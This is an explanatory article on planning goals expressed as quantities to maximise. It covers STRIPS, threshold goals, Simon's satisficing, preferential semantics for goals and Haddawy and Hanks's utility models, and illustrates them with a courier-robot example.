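# Planning goals as quantities to maximise: degrees of success, encodings and their risks

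## What a planner's goal is, and what changes when it is a quantity

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action in advance. The program, called a planner, takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and their effects, and a goal. It returns a plan, usually a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. Engineers use planners to direct systems such as robots, delivery fleets and spacecraft.

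In the usual set-up, a plan either reaches the goal or it does not. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, call this model "simple goal satisfaction". In the proceedings of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996, they found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and were clear about what counted as success, and 55 of them used this model. The goal can instead be a quantity for the planner to maximise, such as the number of parcels delivered. Every plan then succeeds to some degree.

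### States, actions and plans

The basic vocabulary comes from STRIPS, a planner and input language that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971. Most later planning languages build on it. Its smallest unit is the fluent, a feature of the world whose value can change as the agent acts. In STRIPS a fluent, such as "parcel 3 is delivered" or "the robot is at the depot", is either true or false. Other notations allow other kinds of value. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (2013), which uses an older logical notation called the situation calculus, defines a fluent as a predicate or function whose value depends on the situation, so a fluent can also be a number, such as the amount of fuel left in the tank.

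A state assigns a value to every fluent. When all the fluents are true-or-false, a list of the true ones identifies the state, and $n$ fluents give $2^n$ possible states, as *Goal Alignment* (2023) notes in describing the standard model. Ten fluents of the form "parcel $i$ is delivered" give 1,024 possible states.

*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) represents each action $a$ with three lists of fluents: preconditions Pre(a), additions Add(a) and deletions Del(a). The robot can perform $a$ in state $s$ only if every precondition is true in $s$. Performing $a$ changes the state by removing the fluents in Del(a) and then adding those in Add(a). For example, handing over parcel 3 has the preconditions "the robot is at house 3" and "the robot is carrying parcel 3". It adds "parcel 3 is delivered" and deletes "the robot is carrying parcel 3".

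A plan $p$ is a sequence of such actions. Applying them in order from the initial state $s_0$ gives a final state, $\mathrm{result}(p, s_0)$. The empty plan has no actions, so its final state is $s_0$.

A Boolean goal is a set of states $G$, and a plan achieves it if $\mathrm{result}(p, s_0)$ belongs to $G$. In STRIPS, the user defines this set by listing the fluents that must be true at the end, without having to list every state. The other fluents are left open, so "all ten parcels delivered" covers states where the robot is back at the depot or still out on the street. Many planners also attach a cost to each action and look for the lowest-cost plan, but the cost only ranks plans that achieve the goal, so a plan that delivers nine parcels is excluded however low its cost.

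### From a set to a function

Now replace the set $G$ with a function $f$ that assigns a number to every state. Plan $p$ succeeds to degree

$$f(\mathrm{result}(p, s_0))$$

and the planner picks a plan for which this number is at least as high as for any other plan. That is a maximising goal. The definition joins parts with different origins: the result of a plan comes from STRIPS-style planning, the numeric ranking of outcomes from decision theory. Haddawy and Hanks come close to stating it whole. Their utility function assigns a number to a "chronicle", a complete history of the world over one possible execution of the plan. The formula above covers the simpler case in which only the last state of the history counts and each plan has exactly one history.

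The function may be a single numeric fluent, but it need not be. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of hauling rocks to a depot, where three tons are better than two and anything under two tons is useless. One function that fits is zero below two tons and equals the tonnage at two tons or more.

A Boolean goal is the special case in which $f$ is 1 for states in $G$ and 0 for all others. A planner that maximises this $f$ will pick a plan that reaches $G$ whenever one exists, because no state scores above 1. The two formulations differ only when no plan reaches $G$. A classical planner then reports that there is no plan, while the maximiser scores every plan 0 and can return any of them, including the empty one.

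A quantity can also be turned back into a Boolean goal, here called a threshold goal, by choosing a minimum $k$ and letting $G$ be the set of states with $f(s) \ge k$. Planning research that works with numbers often goes no further than threshold goals. In *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025), the states contain real numbers, but the goal is still a set of facts and numeric constraints, each of which holds or fails. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) likewise restricts numeric conditions, including goals, to comparisons of one variable by ≥, > or =.

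A small problem in *Multi-valued Action Languages in CLP(FD)* (2009) shows how a threshold goal ignores differences between outcomes. It has three numeric fluents, here called $x$, $y$ and $z$, each between 1 and 5. At the start $x$ and $y$ are 1, and $z$ is either 1 or 2. One action adds 2 to $y$. The other sets $x$ to the current $y$ plus the value that $z$ had one step earlier. The goal is $x > 4$ after two actions. Taken in that order, the actions raise $y$ to 3 and then set $x$ to 3 plus $z$, which makes 5 if $z$ began at 2. If $z$ began at 1, the same actions give $x = 4$, which fails the goal just as leaving $x$ at 1 would. If the goal were to make $x$ as large as possible, these outcomes would have degrees 5, 4 and 1.

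### A courier robot with ten parcels

Suppose a courier robot is at a depot with ten parcels to deliver. It can follow one of three plans or do nothing. Let $f$ be the number of parcels delivered in the final state.

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Minutes | "All delivered" | "At least 8 delivered" | "As many as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | fails | fails | degree 0 |
| Plan 1 | 4 | 20 | fails | fails | degree 4 |
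| Plan 2 | 8 | 60 | fails | succeeds | degree 8 |
| Plan 3 | 10 | 120 | succeeds | succeeds | degree 10 |

Under "all delivered", only plan 3 meets the goal. The other three rows are equally bad, so delivering eight parcels counts for no more than delivering none. Under "at least 8 delivered", plans 2 and 3 tie, and the planner may return either, although plan 3 takes twice as long and plan 2 leaves two customers waiting. "As many as possible" ranks all four rows without ties, with plan 3 first.

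Suppose a road closes and plan 3 can no longer be carried out. A planner whose goal is "all delivered" then returns no plan, while one whose goal is "as many as possible" returns plan 2, or plan 1 if plan 2 fails as well.

The three goals differ in how finely they sort outcomes. Of the 1,024 combinations of delivered and undelivered parcels, one satisfies "all delivered" and 56 satisfy "at least 8", so each of these goals sorts the combinations into two classes. The count of delivered parcels sorts them into eleven, from 0 to 10. None of the three goals uses the minutes column. Plan 3 would still be best for the maximiser if its last two parcels took a week. Combining time and parcels in one number is a separate encoding problem.

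### Three things that "degree" can mean

"Plan 2 is 80 per cent successful" is a natural thing to say about the table, and an ambiguous one.

The degree in the definition above is the value of a fluent or of a function of fluents, for example 8 parcels. It has a unit, but it need not have a maximum.

If the robot delivers eight of ten parcels, the share of the task completed is 0.8. While the total stays at ten, the number of parcels delivered and the share delivered rank all plans the same way. The rankings can differ once a plan can change the total. If the robot may refuse parcels at the depot, it can accept four and deliver all four. This plan has a higher share than delivering eight of ten (100 per cent rather than 80), but it delivers four fewer parcels.

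The probability of meeting a Boolean goal is different again. *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories* (2012) defines a "plan of goodness $g$" as one that leads to the desired observation with probability $g$, and the planning task as finding a plan whose goodness reaches a given threshold. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* defines the value of a plan as the probability of reaching a goal state. In its running example of building a sand castle, a plan without loops has the value 0.46875, and a plan that keeps trying until the castle stands has the value 1. Each run of the first plan ends either with a castle or without one, so 0.46875 is the chance of getting a castle, not the fraction of it that gets built.

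The readings can favour different plans. Suppose the courier could also gamble on an untested shortcut that delivers all ten parcels with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. Plan 2 delivers eight for certain. The chance of "all delivered" is 0.8 for the gamble and 0 for plan 2, while the chance of "at least 8 delivered" is 0.8 for the gamble and 1 for plan 2.

Comparing the two by parcels takes one more tool, the expected value. When a plan can end in several ways, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. For the gamble that is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 parcels, the same as plan 2. The figure is an average over many repetitions, and no single run of the gamble ever delivers eight. In Haddawy and Hanks's notation, with $U(c)$ for the utility of a chronicle $c$ and $P(c \mid p)$ for the probability that plan $p$ produces it, the expected utility is

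$$EU(p) = \sum_c U(c)\,P(c \mid p).$$

If $U$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this sum is the probability of success, which is why that probability can be taken for a degree of success. Haddawy and Hanks had proved earlier that ranking plans by probability of success always matches ranking them by expected utility only when the utility function is two-valued. With any other function, there is some pair of plans where the one more likely to reach the goal does not have the higher expected utility. The courier's two plans are such a pair if the gamble's chance of success drops to 0.7. The gamble is still the better plan for "all delivered", at 0.7 against 0, but its expected number of parcels is now 7, so a planner that maximises parcels prefers plan 2.

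### What changes with the goal

Haddawy and Hanks list three roles that goals play in planning systems: they define success concisely, limit the search to what is relevant, and set a time beyond which planning has no point. A Boolean goal provides this end point, but a quantity alone does not. In the courier example the count cannot pass ten, but if new parcels reached the depot all day, the task of delivering "as many as possible" would never be finished. One of Haddawy and Hanks's examples is to deliver as many tomatoes as possible to a warehouse, and it ends only because they give deliveries after midnight no value. The search for a plan also loses its natural end. A planner with a Boolean goal can stop at the first plan that works, but a maximiser that has found a plan of degree 8 must still rule out one of degree 9, unless 8 is already known to be the maximum.

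There may also be no best plan. With finitely many states there always is one, because the reachable states have finitely many values and one of these is the highest. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, assumes finitely many states by default. If a numeric fluent has no upper limit, a best plan is no longer guaranteed, since for every plan there may be a longer one that scores more.

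When every plan's outcome is certain, only the order of the scores affects the planner's choice. Squaring the parcel counts gives the four rows of the table scores of 0, 16, 64 and 100, and the planner chooses as before. But squaring changes the decision when the gamble with its 0.7 chance is included. Plan 2 scores 64 and the gamble scores 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the planner now chooses the gamble, which it rejected when each parcel counted for one. Somebody who defines $f$ as the square of the count therefore makes the planner take more risk, perhaps without meaning to.

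Some changes to the numbers leave the planner's choice the same. Multiplying every value by 3 and adding 5 raises plan 2's score from 8 to 29 and the gamble's from 7 to 26, so plan 2 still scores higher. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, two sets of numbers represent the same preferences over uncertain outcomes exactly when one can be turned into the other by such an "affine" change, which multiplies every number by the same positive constant and adds the same constant to each. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a value such as 4.3 means nothing on its own. Its meaning comes from the preferences that the whole set of numbers expresses.

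Even without uncertainty, sizes matter when $f$ adds up several quantities, because each quantity needs a weight. In Haddawy and Hanks's additive model, the ratio of two weights determines how much satisfaction of one goal the agent will give up for more of another. With a Boolean goal, the author doesn't have to decide on these trade-offs but also can't express them.

### Whether a quantity to maximise is a goal at all

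Some researchers would not call "as many as possible" a goal. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as an equivalence set of world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. They draw partly on goal-setting psychology, which advises people to choose specific, measurable and realistic goals. On their account, optimisation and general improvement, "such as increasing reward", are not goals in a narrow sense. Neither specifies a particular value to reach, so there is no point at which the agent has achieved it.

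*Constraining Influence Diagram Structure by Generative Planning* (2013) makes a similar distinction in different terms. It defines a goal as the achievement of a binary condition and an objective as a complete ordering of outcomes. Binary conditions suit tasks such as jumping a chasm or tossing a bean bag into a box, where a near miss is worth little. The paper's system for planning responses to oil spills uses both. Its planner has goals about locating and transporting equipment, and a separate optimiser minimises the expected quantity of oil that reaches the shore.

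Other sources use "goal" more loosely. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Initial States and Goals*, lists "resource goals", such as minimising energy or travel time, as a type of goal. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues allow that the goal of acting may be to bring a system into an optimal configuration.

Rolf and Asada's argument is stronger for improvement than for optimisation, and they treat the two together. *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a post about research on agents that do not optimise, distinguishes optimising, which is looking for an exact or approximate maximum or minimum of a given function, from improving, which is merely doing better on some measure. The courier's "as many as possible" is optimisation with an upper limit. The states in which $f$ has its highest reachable value form a well-defined set, and a planner that reaches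 one of them has finished, even though nobody specified that value beforehand. Where there is no upper limit, a better state can always be reached, and the objection holds in full.

A goal can have degrees of success and still have an end, a point at which it is fully achieved. Rolf and Asada score an action by the negative squared distance between the goal and the action's outcome, and add a penalty for the action itself. Without that penalty, a robot hand that stops two centimetres from a cup scores higher than one that stops at ten, but the score cannot rise above zero, which it reaches when the hand reaches the cup.

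Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate goals from utility functions for another reason, which is to examine whether advanced AI systems would seek power. For that purpose, they take a goal to be a state that an agent prefers and plans to bring about. They point out that nearly any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so that description alone does not show that an agent has a goal in this sense. Their warning about reading goals into behaviour is less relevant to a planner whose user has given it an explicit utility function. Abel and Ho's vocabulary suits that case better. They count both the logical conditions of classical planning and the rewards that a program learns to maximise in reinforcement learning as goal languages. These languages differ in what they can express and in how easily a program can compute with them.

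## From all-or-nothing goals to degrees of success (1955–1998)

### Aspiration levels

The threshold goal is older than STRIPS. In 1955 the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* as a model of how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. Economic theory assumed that agents assign a pay-off to every possible outcome, compare them all and choose the best option. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that people often sort outcomes into two classes, satisfactory (pay-off 1) and unsatisfactory (pay-off 0). He called the line between them the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

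His example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, although any seller would prefer the larger. Simon anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next and never has to choose between the two. Second, if extra money matters less and less as the price rises, a single step from 0 to 1 can be a fair approximation of the seller's preferences.

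Picking out a set of satisfactory outcomes shortens the search for an action, because the decision-maker can stop at the first one whose possible outcomes all belong to the set. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions in chess. He estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he could settle each case after examining fewer than 100 lines of play. Two positions are little evidence, and Simon noted that the method saves work only if the player can recognise a good share of the won positions as won.

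Requiring every possible outcome to be satisfactory rules out the courier's untested shortcut at any aspiration level above zero, because the shortcut delivers ten parcels with probability 0.7 and otherwise none. Simon (1953), in a draft also titled *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, had listed two milder rules. One sets a minimum for the expected pay-off, and the shortcut passes if that minimum is seven parcels. The other limits the probability of falling short of the aspiration level. If the level is eight parcels and the limit is 0.2, the shortcut fails because it falls short with probability 0.3.

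Aspiration levels also work when several quantities matter and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Simon describes a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, who sets a minimum for each of these and accepts a job that meets them all. A courier company could likewise ask for at least eight parcels in at most 90 minutes, which only plan 2 achieves, without deciding how many minutes a parcel is worth. But the minimums don't help the person choose between two jobs that both pass, or between one that fails on salary and one that fails on climate.

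When no option meets the aspiration level, the planner can lower it. Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Suppose the courier's planner starts with "all ten delivered" and the road closes. If it lowers the level one parcel at a time, it finds no plan that delivers nine, then finds plan 2, which delivers eight. A maximiser would choose the same plan, but this planner has to search again at each level.

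In an appendix, Simon showed how a seller who knew the probabilities of future offers could set the acceptance price to maximise the expected sale price. Each day's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and acting optimally afterwards, which can be calculated backwards from the last day. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by day three. Waiting until day three brings $15,000 on average, so that is the acceptance price on day two. A seller who reaches day two therefore has a one-third chance of getting $18,000 and otherwise expects $15,000. This averages $16,000, which is the acceptance price on day one. Maximising the expected sale price thus makes the seller's aspiration level fall as time runs out.

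Simon did not think that real sellers do this, since it takes almost complete knowledge of future offers. They start high, watch the offers and adjust. This way of choosing became known as satisficing, and AI safety researchers have since considered it as a way to limit systems that would otherwise maximise.

### Goals as preferences, all else equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) argued that a Boolean goal gives a planner no reason to prefer one successful plan to another, and no guidance when every plan fails. Many designers had added numerical scoring rules to address this, but without explaining what the scores meant or whether a planner that followed them was acting rationally. Wellman and Doyle proposed treating preferences over outcomes as fundamental, and a goal as a convenient but incomplete summary of them.

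Wellman and Doyle illustrate the difficulty with the "hungry monkey", a stock AI problem in which a monkey must work out how to get some bananas. If the goal is "has bananas", all outcomes with bananas count as equally good. But these outcomes differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got, how ripe they are, whether it slipped on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. When outcomes are described in such detail, many with bananas are worse than many without. So the goal "has bananas" cannot mean that every outcome with bananas is better than every outcome without them.

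Their alternative compares outcomes that differ only in the goal. Write $(\gamma, w)$ for an outcome in which the proposition $\gamma$ is true and everything else is as described by $w$, and $(\neg\gamma, w)$ for the outcome in which $\gamma$ is false and $w$ is the same. Then $\gamma$ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, w) \succeq (\neg\gamma, w)$$

for every $w$ for which both outcomes exist, where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". It is a strict goal if the first outcome is better for at least one $w$. This concerns only what is desirable. In most planning systems, adopting a goal also commits the agent to pursuing it, and Wellman and Doyle deliberately leave that side out.

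Goals in this sense leave some plans unranked. Suppose the courier has ten goals, one for each parcel, and that plan 1 delivers parcels 1 to 4 while plan 2 delivers parcels 3 to 10. The ten goals do not rank plan 2's eight parcels above plan 1's four, because neither plan delivers everything that the other does. Plan 3 delivers all ten but takes longer, so if time matters, all else is not equal and the goals do not rank it above the other two. The maximising goal "as many as possible" settles the ranking by giving one point for every parcel. Wellman and Doyle accept that such fixed increments are consistent with their definition, but believe that they go far beyond what people ordinarily mean when they state a goal.

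"All else equal" also depends on how one lists everything else. Wellman and Doyle call such a list a framing. It describes each outcome by the values of several attributes, and no two outcomes have the same description. In their example, outcomes differ in whether a person is wearing a raincoat, whether she is out in the rain, and whether her dog has fleas. She prefers to be out of the rain and to have a dog without fleas. She would rather wear the coat in the rain, but not otherwise. If the framing has one attribute for each of these facts, neither "I am wearing a raincoat" nor "I am not wearing a raincoat" is a goal, because which one she prefers depends on whether she is in the rain.

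We can keep the attributes for the coat and the dog but replace the one for rain with two others, "out of the rain with a coat on" and "out of the rain without a coat". Every outcome still has its own description. When she is out of the rain, taking the coat off now changes both new attributes too, so only rainy outcomes can differ in the coat alone. In those outcomes wearing the coat is better, so "I am wearing a raincoat" becomes a goal, although her preferences have not changed. If the two new attributes instead described being in the rain with and without a coat, "I am not wearing a raincoat" would become the goal.

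Wellman and Doyle prove that this is possible for any proposition that is sometimes better true and sometimes better false. A goal does not depend on the framing if it holds under an "exact" framing, where every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome. They also suggest repairing a goal like the raincoat by making it conditional ("when out in the rain, wear a coat") or replacing it with the preference behind it, to be dry.

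The definition casts doubt on the usual practice of achieving "A and B" by adopting A and B as separate subgoals. Suppose the courier company wants the robot loaded and charged by morning. Loading the robot is an improvement if it is charged, but makes things worse if it is not, because the parcels are then stuck in a machine that cannot move when another vehicle could have taken them. "Loaded and charged" can then be a goal in a framing that varies the loading only when the robot is charged, but "loaded" alone is not a goal, because it is sometimes worse than its opposite. A planner that loads the robot first and then finds the charger broken has achieved a subgoal and done harm. The same can happen with "A or B". Even a goal that meets the definition may not be worth achieving in a particular case, because the actions needed to achieve it may change other things for the worse.

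The definition extends from propositions to features with many values, such as the cost of an activity, provided that the values are ordered from less to more preferred. "Number of parcels delivered" would then mean that delivering more parcels is better, all else equal. This gives the order of preference but not its strength, so it cannot be used to determine whether the ninth parcel is worth another half-hour, or whether eight certain parcels are better than a chance of ten.

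Simon, like Wellman and Doyle, treats goals as simplifications, but he doubts that people have a complete set of pay-offs to simplify. Wellman and Doyle, by contrast, judge a planner against preferences, even if it never computes a utility. In their view, an aspiration level is legitimate if it fits the underlying preferences, and their definition gives conditions for that fit.

### Utility as a value that depends on the situation

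David Poole's *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (1996) expresses degrees of success as numbers. It uses the situation calculus, where a term such as $do(a, s)$ stands for the situation after the agent tries action $a$ in situation $s$. It adds a predicate $utility(U, S)$, which is true if the utility in situation $S$ is the number $U$. Utility is thus a fluent like any other, and logical rules determine its value from the rest of the state.

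His example is a robot that has to find a key and get into a locked laboratory, with a staircase on the way that it may fall down. The utility rule adds two quantities:

$$\text{utility} = \text{prize} + \text{remaining resources}.$$

The prize is 1,000 if the robot is in the laboratory and has not crashed, −1,000 if it has crashed, and 0 otherwise. Resources start at 200. Each movement uses an amount that depends on the route, and each other action uses 10. In classical planning, entering the laboratory would be the goal, but in Poole's rules it is only a condition for raising one term, the prize.

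Suppose the robot takes the short route past the stairs to the room with the key, picks up the key, goes the long way to the door, unlocks it and enters. It uses 10 units of resources on the first trip, 70 on the second and 30 on the three other actions. That leaves 90, so its utility is 1,090. If it falls on the first trip, which has a probability of 0.1, it keeps 190 units and has a utility of −810. Assuming nothing else can go wrong, the expected utility is 0.9 × 1,090 + 0.1 × (−810) = 900. The long way to the key avoids the stairs but uses 100 units instead of 10, which leaves no resources at the end and gives a certain utility of 1,000, so it is the better choice. A planner that only maximised the chance of getting in would also choose the long way, but it would still do so if that route used 500 units, even though the short route would then have the higher expected utility.

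Poole requires the rules to be "utility complete", meaning that in each possible world every situation has exactly one utility. If no rule covers a case, or two rules give different numbers, the expected utility of a plan is undefined. Whoever writes the rules can check for completeness by confirming that their conditions cover every case and that overlapping conditions never give different utilities, as with the three cases for the prize.

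Utility in this framework depends on the plan's final state. Anything that matters along the way, such as fuel, needs its own fluent so that its effect is recorded in that state. To represent a process that never stops, Poole had to add an arbitrary end point, such as stopping after three years. He also left open which utility functions are worth having, since he wanted a language that could express any of them. Haddawy and Hanks worked on that question.

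### Why the probability of success is not enough

Twelve papers in Haddawy and Hanks's survey did not use simple goal satisfaction. Eight of those used an extended model that Haddawy and Hanks had proposed, which had circulated as a technical report since 1993. The two wanted a planner asked to fetch three books from the library, for example, to bring two if the third was out on loan.

A cautious extension of the classical model would keep the Boolean goal and let the planner maximise the probability of reaching it. Their 1990 result on two-valued utility functions shows how much this would leave out, and the proof is short in outline. Let $G$ be the set of chronicles (complete histories) that end with the goal achieved, and write $P(G \mid p)$ for the probability that plan $p$ produces one of them. The claim is that

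$$P(G \mid p_1) > P(G \mid p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; EU(p_1) > EU(p_2)$$

holds for all pairs of plans exactly when utility has one constant value $h$ on $G$ and a lower constant value $l$ everywhere else.

If utility has this form, then $EU(p) = l + (h - l)\,P(G \mid p)$. Expected utility rises with the probability of success, so the two rankings agree.

For the other direction, suppose that one successful chronicle, $c_1$, has higher utility than another, $c_2$. A plan that leads to $c_2$ for certain is more likely to succeed than one that leads to $c_1$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise fails. But the expected utility of the riskier plan approaches $U(c_1)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ it is higher than $U(c_2)$, and the implication fails. For example, if the courier's goal is "at least 8 delivered", plan 2 is certain to meet it and has an expected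 count of 8. A plan that delivers all ten with probability 0.9 and otherwise none is less likely to meet the goal, but its expected count is 9.

The same argument applies if utility varies among failures. A plan that is certain to end in the better failure has higher expected utility than one that has a tiny chance of success and otherwise ends in the worse failure, even though the second plan is more likely to succeed. So utility must be the same for all successes and the same for all failures. It must also be higher for success, because a plan that is certain to succeed must rank above one that is certain to fail.

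The proof assumes that plans exist for all these combinations of outcomes and probabilities. A particular problem may have so few plans that the rankings agree even under a richer utility function, but someone designing a planner without knowing the problems in advance cannot count on this agreement.

### A utility function built out of goals

An arbitrary utility function over chronicles could express any preference, but someone would have to specify it, and a planner would find nothing in it to work with. A classical planner can look at the goal "parcel 3 is delivered", find the action that has this effect, and work backwards. With a function that only returns a score for a finished history, it can do little more than propose complete plans and compare them. Haddawy and Hanks therefore kept goals as the building blocks. In its simplest form, their utility function is

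$$U(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\,U_{G_i}(c) + k_r\,U_R(c).$$

Here $U_{G_i}(c)$ is the degree to which chronicle $c$ satisfies goal $i$, and $U_R(c)$ scores the plan's effect on resources such as fuel, money and wear on equipment. The weights are $k_1, \ldots, k_n$ and $k_r$.

Adding up separate scores is legitimate only if the agent's preferences separate in the same way. A plain sum requires "additive independence", a condition Haddawy and Hanks took from the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. They explain it with a person who cares about wealth and fame and is offered two coin tosses. One is between being poor and famous and being rich and anonymous, and the other is between being poor and anonymous and being rich and famous. Both give an even chance of wealth and an even chance of fame, and they differ only in whether the two come together. If her preferences are additive,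 she does not care which coin she tosses.

A weaker condition, "mutual utility independence", requires only that her attitude to gambles on some of the attributes stays the same at every fixed level of the others. The formula then gains product terms. With two goals and scores between 0 and 1, it is

$$U = k_1 U_1 + k_2 U_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,U_1 U_2.$$

If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 0.5, the product disappears and the plain sum remains. If both are 0.1, achieving one goal alone is worth 0.1 and achieving both is worth 1. The formula can therefore make two goals worth much more together than apart, but it cannot make them worthless apart, because the agent would then care about one goal only when the other holds, which violates the condition. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m. They treat this as a single goal, which scores 1 if the truck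 is both loaded and fuelled by then and 0 otherwise.

Preferences for two goals can be independent even if achieving one affects the chance of achieving the other. Suppose a truck should be clean and at the depot by noon, but the only road there is muddy. Perhaps no plan can achieve both goals, but the independence assumption still holds as long as a clean truck is worth the same whether or not it arrives on time.

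Checking the assumption properly means testing preferences over every subset of goals and resources. Keeney and Raiffa proved that fewer tests suffice, but Haddawy and Hanks concede that even those are impossible for many problems. In practice, an analyst asks the decision-maker about a few points and then asks some general questions. Haddawy and Hanks write that whether the assumptions are reasonable is subjective and depends on the person and the problem.

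#### Partial satisfaction and lateness

Each goal has its own function, which scores what the plan achieves and when. For a goal with a deadline,

$$U_G(c) = \sum_{i=d}^{h} k_i\,u(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is what the plan achieves at time $i$, $u$ is the value of that achievement, and $k_i$ is the weight of that moment. These weights are separate from the ones that balance whole goals against each other. The sum begins at the deadline $d$, which Haddawy and Hanks define unusually as the earliest time at which the achievement has value. It ends at the horizon $h$.

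The function $u$ expresses partial satisfaction. In the example of hauling rocks, $u$ is zero for anything under two tons. When an achievement has no natural numerical measure, the designer assigns the values by hand. If the goal is to have a certain block on top of a red one, $u$ might be 1 if the block underneath is red, 0.7 if it is another colour and 0 if there is no block underneath. Haddawy and Hanks consider a 1991 model by Etzioni the most similar to theirs among earlier work that applied decision theory to planning and control. Etzioni's model also has a function for the extent to which a state satisfies a goal. Designers of agent programming languages later built their own measures of partial completion.

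The time weights represent how much lateness the user will tolerate. In the tomato example, deliveries have full value from 8 a.m. to noon and then lose value steadily until midnight. The five hourly points from 8 a.m. to noon each get a weight of 1/10. The twelve from 1 p.m. to midnight get 12/156, 11/156 and so on down to 1/156. Each group adds up to one half, because the user considers a steady stream of deliveries all morning as good as the same stream all afternoon and evening. If $u$ is proportional to tonnage, a ton at 1 p.m. is worth about three quarters of a ton at noon, and a ton at midnight about a sixteenth.

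Simon's aspiration levels create a technical problem here. Suppose the warehouse needs 100 tons and has no use for more. A delivery at 7 p.m. is valuable if nothing has arrived yet, but worthless if 100 tons already have. The value of one hour's delivery depends on how much arrives in the other hours, so simply adding up the hourly values gives the wrong answer. Haddawy and Hanks fix this by counting, for each hour, only the tons that do not take the total above 100. If 95 tons have arrived and the truck brings 10, only 5 count. The hourly values can then be added, and the goal has degrees of success only up to the aspiration level.

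#### A calculation

Haddawy and Hanks work through the case of four tons of tomatoes that are due in 240 minutes, with a horizon at 280 minutes. To find the time weights, the analyst asks the user to compare gambles. The user might, for instance, have to name the probability $p$ at which two things are equally attractive: a small delivery in the first minute for certain, or a chance $p$ of the same delivery in each of the 40 minutes and otherwise nothing. The answers in the example fit a straight line:

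$$k_i = \frac{41 - i}{820} \qquad (i = 1, \ldots, 40).$$

The user is also risk-neutral, so value is proportional to weight, and $u(a) = 10a$ for $a$ tons. One ton in the first minute therefore scores 10 × 40/820, or about 0.488. A ton that arrives 20 minutes later scores half as much.

| Plan | Possible outcome | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ton in minute 1, 1 ton in minute 2 | 0.5 | 0.963 |
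| A | 2 tons in minute 1 | 0.5 | 0.976 |
| B | 2 tons in minute 2 | 0.6 | 0.951 |
| B | 2 tons in minute 1 | 0.4 | 0.976 |

Plan A has an expected utility of 0.970 and plan B 0.961, so a planner with this function ranks A higher. Both plans always deliver two tons, and A delivers more of them in the first minute on average.

Both plans deliver only half of what the warehouse wants, so 0.97 is not a degree of completion. Haddawy and Hanks set the scale so that spreading the four tons evenly over the 40 minutes, at a tenth of a ton per minute, scores 1. Delivering all four tons in the first minute scores 1.95.

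They then add fuel: $U(c) = U_G(c) + 0.02\,U_R(c)$, where $U_R$ runs from 0 to 1. The weight of 0.02 is easier to judge when converted into minutes of delay. Each minute reduces a ton's value by 10/820, or about 0.012, so the full range of fuel use matters as much as delaying one ton by just over a minute and a half. Anyone who finds that trade-off absurd can conclude that the weight is wrong.

### Planning with the model

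An optimising planner cannot stop at the first plan that works, but it can discard many plans before finishing them. Haddawy and Hanks give a rule for when this is safe. Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C, and having only B on C is worth 0.5. There are ten points between the deadline and the horizon, each with a weight of 0.1. One unfinished plan has at least a 0.9 probability of having B on C from the deadline onwards, so its expected utility is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whatever steps the planner adds later. A second unfinished plan has at least a 0.95 probability of not having B on C at any of the first seven points. At best, it completes the tower immediately after those points in these cases and by the deadline in the rest, so its expected utility is at most 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335. Because this is less than 0.45, the planner can drop the second plan without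 finishing it.

Mike Williamson and Steve Hanks built the planner PYRRHUS on this idea and described it in *Utility-Directed Planning* (1994). PYRRHUS assumes that the effects of actions are certain. It computes the highest and lowest utility that any completion of an unfinished plan could have, and rejects the plan if the highest is below what another plan guarantees. Williamson and Hanks tested it on 13 cargo-delivery problems, which they turned into optimisation problems with various deadlines, weights and fuel costs. Search rules written for the ordinary problems, where any plan that reaches the goal will do, also sped up the search for the best plan, and usually by more. The rules quickly led PYRRHUS to a good plan, whose utility it could then use to reject others.

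When the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, finding the best plan was sometimes easier than finding any plan that reached the goal. It was consistently harder when the deadline was so late that even a minimal plan met it. A likely reason is that each extra minute after the deadline lowers a plan's utility, so slow plans soon prove worse, while extra minutes before the deadline don't affect utility and leave many plans tied.

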